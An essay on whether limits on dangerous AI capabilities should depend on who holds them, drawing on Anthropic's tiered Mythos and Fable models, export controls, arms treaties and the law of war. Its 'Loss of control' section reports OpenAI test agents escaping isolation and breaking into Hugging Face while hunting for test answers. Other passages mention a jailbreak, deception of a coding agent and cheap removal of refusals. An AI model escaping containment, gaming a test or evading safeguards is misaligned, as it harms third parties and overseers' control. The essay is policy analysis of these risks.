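# Whether restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities should depend on who controls them

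## What it means for a restriction to depend on who holds a capability

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them, and some could help a person design a dangerous pathogen. Companies and governments limit who may use such capabilities. A restriction is equal if it applies in the same way to every company, government and group, and selective if it is looser or tighter depending on who holds the capability. Both kinds already exist, and people disagree about which is safer.

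In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In its system card, the technical document that a developer publishes alongside a model, Anthropic gave the large increase in capabilities as its reason for withholding public release. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners of an access programme for defenders, and reports that more than 40 further organisations also had access. Other large banks were joining within days, according to The Star's *Wall Street banks try out Anthropic’s Mythos as US urges testing* (2026).

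The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, also had the model, according to two unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the time, the Department was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and trying to cut it off. In April it was unclear how the agency was using the model; most organisations with access were scanning their own systems for weaknesses. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* later relayed a Financial Times report that the agency was using Mythos for cyberattacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site to adapt it. It was unclear whether those engineers had any part in live operations. The public had no access, a bank was using the model to protect itself, and an intelligence agency was reportedly using it to break into other people's networks. By late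 June, parts of the NSA had lost access to the next version after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

Since that June Anthropic has offered one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable for general use and Mythos for a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers, and described them as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. Version 5.2, released in November, keeps this arrangement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when a member of the public asks Fable 5.2 for a working exploit or a penetration test (a trial break-in), an automatic filter blocks the request and an older model answers instead. Most requests about biology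 research are handled the same way. Mythos 5.2, which lacks those filters, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. The model sold to the public therefore already has the restricted ability, and vetted organisations get the same model with a filter removed.

### Basic terms

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause mass harm if somebody used it, stole it or released it. The definition doesn't require malice, so autonomous hacking is a dangerous capability whether a careful bank or a criminal gang has it, although the likelihood of harm may be very different.

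Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and security that limit what a model will do and who can obtain it. They can be too strict or too lax. Anthropic tuned the first Fable filters so cautiously that they sometimes caught harmless requests, and it reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. They also failed to stop a jailbreak (a technique for getting round safeguards) that prompted American export controls on the models in June. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

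"Dual-use" has a narrow and a wide sense. *Double-edged tech*, a CFG policy brief from about mid-2024, takes the narrow sense from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, which applies the term to items, including software, that serve both civilian and military purposes. The brief also notes a much broader American rule on pathogen research, which covers work that might affect public health, crops, animals or the environment. Here the word covers anything useful for both protection and attack, or for both civilian and military ends. Bug-finding is dual-use in both of these ways. The bank's engineer and the intruder both need to know where the flaw is, and their work differs only afterwards, when one writes a patch and the other writes an exploit. If the ability could be split into a safe part and a harmful part, a developer could publish the first and restrict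 the second, and there would be much less reason to consider who holds it.

A developer can sometimes give customers some of the benefit of a capability without letting them direct it freely. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them, runs on Mythos 5.2, and business customers outside the vetting programme may use it.

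Open weights are a model's published parameters, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model and alter it, including by removing its refusals. A selective restriction needs someone to control access, and nobody can do that once the weights are public. According to an estimate in Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*, the best open-source models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a scheme that gives a capability only to chosen users will work only for months, unless another rule also covers the publication of weights.

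### Developers, users and states

A holder is anyone who can direct a capability. The first holder, and one that is easy to overlook, is the developer that runs the model. Anthropic still had Mythos Preview when it withheld the model from the public. A rule about access limits what outsiders can do but doesn't restrict the developer's own staff, computers or experiments.

Users hold a capability on the developer's terms. They can direct the model only as far as its safeguards allow, and the developer can monitor their use and revoke their access. The weights stay with the developer or its cloud providers, so a bank that uses Mythos has something closer to supervised access than to ownership.

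A state can hold a capability through an agency that uses a model, as the NSA did, or by giving orders to a developer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI prolomila systémy NSA během několika hodin?* (Letem světem Applem, 2026) reports that the company switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't check the nationality of millions of users. A state may also want more than a developer is willing to give. According to Axios, the Pentagon demanded Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", while the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. By August, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models, and the agency had taken a key role in the government's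 voluntary testing programme.

A restriction can be strict for one kind of holder and absent for another. A limit on what users may do with a model does not bind a government that can commandeer it, and a treaty among governments may not cover companies. A proposal to restrict "everyone" therefore needs to be checked for whom it actually covers.

### What a rule can depend on

A restriction can depend on four kinds of facts about a holder. The first is identity, which includes its name, nationality and alliances, and whether it is a company or a ministry. A holder usually cannot change these by behaving better. The second is its aims, meaning what it wants the capability for and, more broadly, what it values. The third is competence and security, meaning whether it can run the system without accidents and protect it from theft. The fourth is accountability, meaning whether anyone outside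 can see what the holder does and penalize misconduct.

A rule is value-neutral if it takes no account of a holder's aims or values. Such a rule can still treat holders differently. Take a licence to work with a dangerous virus, and two laboratories that apply for it. The inspector checks the airlocks, the locks on the freezers, the training of the staff and the records, then licenses one laboratory and refuses the other. The inspector has not asked which of them has the nobler research programme. The test was the same for both and the results differed, because one laboratory was leakier. (Licensing in practice may add background checks on staff, which bring identity and aims back in; the example is the pure case.)

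A rule is identity-blind if it would give the same result after two holders exchanged names and passports. The laboratory licence is both value-neutral and identity-blind, but a rule can have one property without the other. A rule that admitted every company from one country and no others would be value-neutral, since nobody's purposes would matter, but not identity-blind. An offer of hacking tools to anyone in the world who could prove a defensive purpose would be identity-blind but would depend entirely on aims. Whether restrictions should depend on who controls a capability is therefore two questions, whether aims should count and whether identity should count, and a person can answer yes to one and no to the other.

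In practice, a holder's identity and aims are hard to separate because identity is often used as evidence of aims. An official who refuses an export to a buyer in a rival country may know nothing about the buyer's plans and use nationality as a proxy for them. How well nationality predicts those plans is a factual question, separate from whether aims should count at all.

A restriction can also single out holders by their size, regardless of their nationality or aims. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that American law on the most advanced AI should place its duties on large developers, identified by a trigger such as a firm's yearly spending on AI research. They reject the usual alternative, a threshold on the computing power used to train a model, as a proxy that becomes outdated. Their example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that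 the governor vetoed in 2024 and that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's small o1-mini model almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. A spending trigger would cover a firm whatever models it built, and it would let regulators address matters that are not properties of a model, such as how a developer guards against sabotage by insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. The rule would apply to these firms without naming them, and to any other firm that spent enough.

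### Capabilities, uses and outcomes

Rules differ in what they restrict as well as whom. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions that matter in AI policy but have no frontier developer, including the European Union, Japan, India and Brazil, and sorts the prohibitions by target. A capability prohibition covers what a system can do, regardless of how it is used. A use prohibition covers a particular application, regardless of what else the system can do. An outcome prohibition covers a specified harmful result, regardless of design or intent, so it is value-neutral by construction.

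Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, and 19 of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. None of the 127 defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. One covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None covers offensive hacking, the ability that Anthropic judged too dangerous to release, though ordinary computer-crime law still applies to the break-in. The mapping excludes the United States and China, where developers build the leading models, and excludes defence and national security everywhere, so it counts only civilian rules in countries that mostly import the technology.

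The question of who holds a capability is more pressing when a rule restricts the capability itself than when it restricts uses or outcomes. Schwab and colleagues point out that an evaluator can test a capability before release, whereas a regulator can enforce a rule on uses or outcomes only after misconduct or harm. Under a use rule, then, everyone may hold the tool, and the law punishes those who misuse it. That is a sensible way to govern most things, but it is much less reassuring where the first misuse could kill a great many people, since no penalty would undo it. Under a capability rule, regulators have to decide in advance how to treat holders who have done nothing wrong yet, and the rule must either bind all of them or give somebody the job of choosing the exceptions.

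### Five existing rules

The rules below combine these elements differently. Two are arms treaties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it gives every company that provides such a model the same duties. Systems built exclusively for military or national-security purposes fall outside the Act. American export controls have limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, according to CFG, and the order of June 2026 applied export controls to models. The company scheme is Anthropic's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites applications from organisations with "beneficial applications" in cybersecurity or biomedical research, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

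| Rule | Does identity count? | Do aims count? | What else counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No; one ban for all member states | Only the purpose of the chemicals, by one standard for all | Declarations and inspections |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes; only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 rank as nuclear-weapon states | Not for that ranking; other members must keep nuclear work peaceful | Inspections in the other member states |
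| EU AI Act, duties on the most capable models | No, among companies | No | Testing, incident reports, fines |
| US export controls | Yes; destination and nationality | Partly; licensing is meant to prevent diversion to hostile users | The exporter's licence |
| Anthropic's trusted-access scheme | Yes; vetted organisations only | Yes; cyber defence or life-science research | Data retention for monitoring |

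Supporters of equal restrictions argue that any holder can have an accident, lose a model to thieves or change its intentions, so a capability too dangerous for one holder is too dangerous for all. Supporters of selective restrictions answer that attackers will eventually get the capability, and that defenders and responsible governments need it first. Others would let any holder qualify by passing the same test of competence, security and accountability, regardless of its aims or nationality.

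## Harm that needs no bad intention

The first argument for equal restriction, that a weapon able to destroy a city is dangerous whatever its owner wants, comes from nuclear disarmament. Its classic statement is *Weapons of Terror* (2006), the report of the international Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, chaired by Hans Blix, who had led the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq. The commissioners described a view common in the five recognised nuclear states, that their own weapons are tolerable while the same weapons in additional countries are a danger. They rejected the suggestion that "nuclear weapons in the hands of some pose no threat". Governments with such weapons can act responsibly or recklessly, they wrote, and "may also change over time". As long as any nuclear weapons remain, somebody may one day use them "by design or accident". The synopsis calls this a "high risk"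 and the chapter on nuclear weapons only "a risk", and neither passage quantifies it.

In a lecture in Monterey, California, in January 2013, then UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said he wanted education to teach that "there are no right hands for wrong weapons", according to UN News' *World can no longer procrastinate on disarmament issues* (2013). He was answering a stock phrase of security policy about weapons "falling into the wrong hands". A longer version from that April is the title of a United Nations press release, *There are no right hands that can handle these wrong weapons* (2013).

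In *Reviving Disarmament*, an interview with Arms Control Today, Blix granted that some regimes are more ruthless and reckless than others, but maintained that nobody's nuclear weapons are in secure hands. On this view, some danger remains however well a holder behaves. The differences between holders matter a great deal if that remaining danger is small, but little if it is already intolerable. Nuclear disarmers can oppose every holder without giving up much, because a warhead has hardly any use except as a threat. Bug-finding AI is dual-use, so taking it away from everyone would also prevent its beneficial uses.

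A dangerous AI capability can lead to disaster even when its holder means well, through accident, theft, a change of leadership or loss of control. In a theft, and sometimes after a change of leadership, someone does intend harm, but no inspector vetted that person.

### Accident

In 1954 American physicists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The physicist Michael Nielsen explains in *Which Future?* (2026) that the designers had wrongly treated one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb as inert. The extra 9 megatons equalled about 600 Hiroshima bombs. Fallout killed a disputed number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. A few years earlier, physicists had calculated whether a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and had correctly concluded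 that it would not.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites a similar but smaller case from biology, in which researchers accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed mice vaccinated against mousepox. Neither group wanted the result, so an official who asked about their aims beforehand would have learned nothing useful.

Asking about the competence of Castle Bravo's designers might have helped more than asking about their intentions, though they were about as competent as anyone alive. Competence does reduce accidents over time. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years, as Nielsen notes. But the industry learned largely by investigating crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study. A developer can learn this way from a model that deletes a customer's files, but not from an accident with a pandemic pathogen.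 The case for equal restriction is therefore strongest for capabilities whose first accident could be very large.

### Theft

The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. It used the tool to gather intelligence and did not tell Microsoft about the flaw for years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online, along with other NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established how the group obtained them. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

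On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began to spread using EternalBlue. It encrypted the files on each machine it reached and demanded payment. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office later found that it had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health-service trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the affair to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military.

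Few holders would have had more technical skill than the NSA, and the American government had no doubts about the agency's aims, but neither its skill nor its aims constrained whoever obtained a copy of EternalBlue. The owner of stolen software may not notice the theft, as the owner of a stolen missile would, because copying leaves the original in place. The same is true of an AI model's weights. A stolen model could be worse than EternalBlue. Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited once it knew about it, but a model that finds flaws can keep finding new ones after it is stolen.

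The Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission argued that larger nuclear stocks increase the danger of leakage and misuse. For AI, this danger depends most on how many places store the weights. A bank with supervised access has no weights to lose, and an intruder who steals its login can do damage only until the developer notices and cuts off access. Giving fifty firms supervised access may therefore add less risk of theft than giving one more government a copy of the weights.

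### A change of leadership

In remarks reported by Democracy Now!, Blix said that people may be satisfied that a government is very responsible, "but the next day that government may be overthrown". In the 1970s, for example, the United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters, then among the most advanced in the world, to its ally the Shah of Iran. After the 1979 revolution, they belonged to the Islamic Republic.

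A political upheaval can also create new holders. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were left with nuclear weapons on their soil. All three gave them up and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as did South Africa, which had built its own. So a new leadership can be more careful than the old one. But any judgement about a holder will eventually go out of date, and nobody knows in advance when.

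Companies change faster than states. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. An outsider who had approved OpenAI to hold dangerous capabilities because of its board or its chief executive would have had to reconsider that approval twice in a week.

Selective restriction works tolerably when control of a user changes, but badly when control of an organization that possesses the model changes, because the capability is then harder to take back. A developer can end a customer's access on the day the customer gets a new owner. It cannot do that to a government that has its own copy of the weights, and if the developer's own leadership changes, there may be nobody except the state with authority over it.

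### Loss of control

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had developed the models and controlled them itself, and it wanted to measure a danger. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and believed it had isolated them from the internet. The agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion.

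Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

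Nobody has found malice in any part of the incident. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and reports that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face's own report supports that account. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, with some caution. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying he believed "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

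Experts disagree about whether to call this loss of control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls talk of "rogue" models unhelpful. It argues that the models followed their operators' instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the operators had not reliably enforced any boundaries. It adds that talk of rebellion draws attention away from the people who switched off the safeguards and isolated the test badly. (Woodward is also the expert in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, who denies that the agent went rogue, so the two sources count as one opinion.) In its August technical report, as summarized in CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded instead that alignment, meaning the fit between what a system does and what its makers want, had failed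 as much as security had.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If the fault lay in containment, a regulator could require better containment from every developer and refuse those that fell short. If it lay in how the models pursue goals, even the most careful developer may have the same problem if it trains models in a similar way. On either account, a test of the developer's aims would have been useless, because OpenAI would easily have passed. It was measuring a model's dangerous abilities before release, as safety advocates ask developers to do. Rules about public release barely cover internal tests like this one.

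On 6 August, about two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the BBC reported that Meta had become the latest firm to say its AI had hacked another company (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski). The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, with four repositories stolen, but it shows that a developer with an ordinary, even protective, purpose can end up attacking strangers. Meta's announcement suggests that the problem is not confined to OpenAI.

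### When the system obeys

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if any group builds a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people at almost every mental task) with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. In their view, it does not matter who the builders are or whether they mean well, because nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its makers intend. They call for a worldwide ban.

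The argument that it doesn't matter who builds a superintelligence depends entirely on the premise that no one knows how to make one reliably obedient. If one developer learned how and its rivals did not, it would matter very much which of them built one first. The break-in at Hugging Face is only weak evidence for the premise, since it involved far less capable systems and, on one reading, had more to do with poor isolation than with strange goals.

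Nielsen accepts that a superintelligence might escape control but thinks people give that possibility too much attention. He thinks the danger remains even if the system obeys: "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred." He starts from the claim that deep understanding of nature is dual-use. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. A system that understands biology well enough to design gene therapies will also understand a good deal about what makes a virus dangerous.

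Developers answer that they train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen replies that refusals are unstable because they depend on social agreement about which answers to forbid. Armies, open-source groups and companies will differ on that, but all of them can pursue the fixed target "understand reality". Removing refusals is also cheap. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars altering an open model so that it became far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. So even if one company's system stays obedient and harmless, others will build versions without refusals.

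He goes further and argues that work on obedience can increase the danger. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers developed it, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to sell. ChatGPT's success then helped to set off the present race, which brought powerful systems closer.

Nielsen names several weak points in his argument. It assumes that there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity, and he says that nobody yet knows of one. He thinks the best reply is that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose, by controlling equipment, screening orders and policing, and that they would have obedient AI to help them. An obedient system might also decline to develop dangerous technology, or warn of it. That would help only if whoever controls the system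 wanted it to behave this way, so the risk still depends on how many people control such systems and what they choose.

### How many holders, and which ones

In an example with invented numbers, five holders of a capability each have a 1% chance per year of deliberately misusing it and a 2% chance per year of losing it to thieves or causing an accident with it. The risks are independent and constant. Each holder's chance of getting through a year without an event is then 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%. Five holders over ten years make fifty holder-years, so the chance of no events is 0.9702⁵⁰, or about 22%, and the chance of at least one is about 78%.

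Suppose an infallible examiner admits only holders who will never misuse the capability. Theft and accidents can still happen, so the chance of harm falls to 64%. If the regulator instead examines nobody's aims but allows one holder rather than five, the chance falls to 26%. In the second row of the table, by contrast, misuse is more likely than theft or accident, at 5% compared with 0.1%.

| Invented yearly risks for each holder | Five holders | Five holders, aims perfectly vetted | One holder, not vetted | One holder, aims perfectly vetted |
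|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse 1%, theft or accident 2% | 78% | 64% | 26% | 18% |
| Misuse 5%, theft or accident 0.1% | 93% | 5% | 41% | 1% |

In the second row, perfect vetting provides nearly all the risk reduction, so a regulator who ignored holders' aims would be making a serious mistake. With five holders, perfect vetting reduces risk more than cutting to one holder does when misuse is at least roughly four times as likely as theft and accident combined. If the risk of theft or accident is 2% a year, the risk of misuse would have to be about 8% a year.

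The comparison overstates the benefit of vetting aims, because real vetting is never perfect. An alternative is to inspect holders' security and competence, regardless of their aims. If such inspections only halved the risk of theft and accident in the first row, from 2% to 1%, the ten-year figure for five holders would be 63%, about the same as with perfect vetting of their aims.

The independence assumption is doubtful because one gang of thieves might rob several holders that use the same software. A theft also creates a new holder, whose risks the sum leaves out. A more serious fault is that the example counts every event as equally bad. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a test result, and destruction would not have helped them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, had leaders who wanted to bring about the end of the world.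 Nielsen recounts that they tried several times to attack people with chemical and biological weapons, and killed dozens. Because a malicious holder aims for the worst outcome, while an accident may be more or less severe, a 1% chance of deliberate misuse may deserve more weight than a 2% chance of an accident.

Nobody knows the real values. The published cases include both kinds. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to spy on roughly thirty organisations, after deceiving the model about the group's purpose. Counting such cases gives a poor estimate of either rate, because companies report only what they detect and choose to disclose. There are no recorded cases of deliberate mass killing with AI to count.

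Reducing the number of holders is harder in practice than in the example, and it has dangers of its own. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said after the Hugging Face breach that such break-ins were possible with technology available well outside the leading laboratories, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). If he is right, far more than five holders already have the hacking capability. A sole holder of a very powerful system would also have nobody to restrain it. Nielsen, who distrusts any plan that relies on good intentions, also calls trust in a governing authority "a single point of failure, and a recipe for authoritarianism". The example leaves out this risk, which grows as the number of holders shrinks.

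### "Guns don't kill people"

Opponents of gun control also say that the instrument has no intentions, but they conclude that the law should deal with the person who fires the gun rather than restrict the gun itself. This is close to the opposite of equal restriction, so the premise alone cannot justify both conclusions.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the premise in his essay *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), arguing that people have values and artefacts do not. Critics often cite the low road bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses is said to have designed so that buses carrying poor and black New Yorkers could not pass under them. Pitt answers that someone who studies the plans of such a bridge will find its height but no values. Moses may have had disgraceful motives, but they were his, not the bridge's. Pitt's claim is about where values are found, and no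 conclusion about gun law follows from it alone.

Nielsen says something very similar when he calls the understanding inside a biological model "fundamentally value-free", but he differs from the gun lobby in what he adds. The gun lobby's slogan depends on the premise that serious harm reaches people only when somebody decides to cause it, and usually also on the premise that the threat of punishment will deter or stop enough of the people who might decide to. The case for equal restriction adds that harm can also occur when nobody has decided on it, or after someone other than the approved holder has obtained the instrument, and that it may be too large for later punishment to be of any use.

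David Morrow, another philosopher, argued against the slogan's extra premise in a 2014 article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. He takes the neutrality of technology to mean that a technology can have bad effects on balance only if its users have vicious preferences, and he argues that this is false. A technology makes some actions easier or more rewarding. If it makes people gain more by not cooperating, it can trap them in an outcome that none of them wanted. For example, every trawler crew would like the fish to last, but with better trawlers each crew catches more today because the others will. Technology can also tempt people with a benefit now that leads to a larger loss later. Developers who would all prefer another month of testing, but who each gain by releasing first, are in the same position as the trawler crews.

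Morrow's argument undermines the step that gun-control opponents need, from "the instrument has no aims" to "only people with bad aims make it dangerous". It does not refute Pitt about whether a bridge contains a value, because the two men mean different things by neutrality.

For guns, the step is roughly accurate as a description. The Pew Research Center, in *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* (2023), reported 48,830 gun deaths in 2021, of which 549 were accidents. Nearly all the rest were suicides and murders, in which somebody meant to fire. Many people conclude that guns need tighter control anyway, because a gun makes a passing intention lethal. Guns belong in the second row of the table, where aims matter most, while a pathogen that can escape from a laboratory and spread by itself may belong in the first.

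## Why rules might ignore what holders say they intend

It seems obvious that a rule should consider a holder's aims where misuse is more likely than accident or theft, as with guns. The second argument for equal restriction is that even when aims matter, a rule based on them may work badly, because nearly every holder believes its own aims are good, or at least says so.

If a law exempted developers who intended to make AI safe, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would all claim the exemption, perhaps sincerely. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, partly as a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and said that an AI built to seek the truth would be the safest kind.

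### The justice of a war and the rules of fighting

Lawyers have dealt with the same problem in war by separating two questions. The first is whether a state may go to war. The United Nations Charter allows this only with Security Council authorization or in self-defence against an armed attack. The second is how soldiers may fight once a war has begun. For example, they must not target civilians and must treat prisoners humanely. The rules of fighting permit and forbid the same things whether or not a soldier's cause is just, a principle that Lazar, in *The Morality and Law of War*, calls the legal equality of combatants.

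The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977 and joined by 169 states by April 2010, protects the people it covers regardless of what either side is said to be fighting for. Its preamble, reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), rules out any adverse distinction based on "the causes espoused by or attributed to the Parties". So a government can't escape its duties by claiming noble aims or by accusing the enemy of evil ones. The preamble also says that nothing in the Protocol legitimizes aggression, so equal treatment does not imply that both sides are in the right.

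After states outlawed aggressive war in the twentieth century, some people naturally asked why an aggressor's soldiers should keep the same rights as their victims. Roberts (2008), in *The equal application of the laws of war*, calls giving the more justified side different rights and duties "unsound in conception" and impossible to implement effectively.

A fighter's cause still matters in some cases. The Protocol's first article extends it to peoples fighting colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes, so the cause can help decide whether the Protocol applies, although both sides have the same duties once it does. In 1987 President Reagan declined to ask the Senate to ratify the Protocol, partly because he considered this clause vague and politicized. The principle is also less secure in civil wars. *Equality of belligerents between states and armed groups* describes it as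 well defined mainly for international conflicts, and a government can usually prosecute rebels merely for fighting.

Rules can ignore the parties' causes and still take account of other differences between them. In *On a Differential Law of War*, Blum (2011) asks whether duties in war should vary with a party's capabilities, as duties in trade and environmental law often do. Under such a rule, a richer army might have to take more care to spare civilians, whatever its cause.

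### A gas ban with an exception for the just side

If states agreed to ban poison gas in war except for the side whose cause was just, both governments would announce at the start of a war that their cause was just, and most of their soldiers would believe it. Both general staffs would therefore read the exception as permission. A government that privately doubted its own cause would still expect the enemy to claim the exception, so it would stockpile gas too and might be tempted to use it first.

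If gas were banned only for aggressors, a court might decide after the war which side was the aggressor. But the winners would probably run the court, and they would find that only the losers had used gas illegally. That would give both sides another reason to win by any means. During the war, the ban would restrain only a government that admitted to being the aggressor, and very few governments do.

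If a ban on gas applies regardless of who is in the right, the parties need to establish only whether somebody has used it. That can be difficult, but it is much easier than agreeing on who is in the right, and it lets each side make its restraint depend on the other's. Many states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas and germs in war, on the condition that they could reply in kind. States have not always kept to the treaty, but that condition depended on what an enemy did, not on why it was fighting.

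In *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles*, McMahan writes that the philosopher Michael Walzer regarded protection from particular weapons as a "war right". Unlike a person's right not to be murdered, a war right exists only because the parties have agreed to it. If the ban on gas weapons is a bargain of this kind, both sides must gain from keeping it, and a side that had to give up gas while its enemy kept its own would gain nothing.

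The argument applies only partly to AI, because it depends on the belligerents applying the exception to themselves. States and AI developers would often do the same, since a government decides whether its own hacking is defensive and a developer decides what to run on its own computers. But Anthropic decides whether a bank gets access to Mythos, and although Anthropic may judge badly, the bank's opinion of itself doesn't settle the matter. The gas example is therefore a strong objection to exceptions that holders grant themselves, but a much weaker one to schemes in which someone else assesses the holders.

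### McMahan's case for an equal law between unequal soldiers

Jeff McMahan, the philosopher who reported Walzer's remark, is also the best-known critic of the idea that soldiers on both sides are moral equals. He thinks that soldiers who fight without a just cause, whom he calls unjust combatants, do wrong when they kill the soldiers who resist them, even if they obey every rule of fighting. He writes that it is hard to see how any means to an unjust end could be anything but wrongful.

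Defenders of moral equality sometimes say that soldiers, like boxers, consent to the risk of attack. McMahan, in *Laws of War*, replies with the example of a young Pole who rushes to enlist when he learns that the Nazis have invaded. His uniform marks him as a target, and he may wear it to draw fire away from civilians, but he has not given the Nazis permission to kill him. Other defenders say that anyone who threatens others becomes a legitimate target. Hardly anybody believes this outside war, because it would give a mugger a right of self-defence when his victim fights back.

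Others blame the state and its leaders for an unjust war and treat soldiers as mere instruments. McMahan finds it absurd to hold only a handful of Nazi leaders responsible for millions of deaths, when most of those leaders never killed anyone themselves. He also rejects the view that war has its own morality, made up of whichever rules work best, because he thinks war differs from other conflicts only in scale and complexity.

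If McMahan is right, a lawmaker who always knew which side in a war was just would give the two sides different rights. McMahan still wants the law to give both sides the same rights for now, because most soldiers believe their war is just, including most of those who are wrong, and no authority corrects them. As a result, "whatever is legally permitted to the just will be done by the unjust".

Applying this reasoning to civilians, he thinks that soldiers with a just cause might occasionally be justified in killing a civilian who bore heavy responsibility for an unjust war, but that a law permitting this would be disastrous. Unjust combatants would claim the permission too, and just ones would use it more often than they should. So even a holder whose aims really are good may abuse an exception made for good aims.

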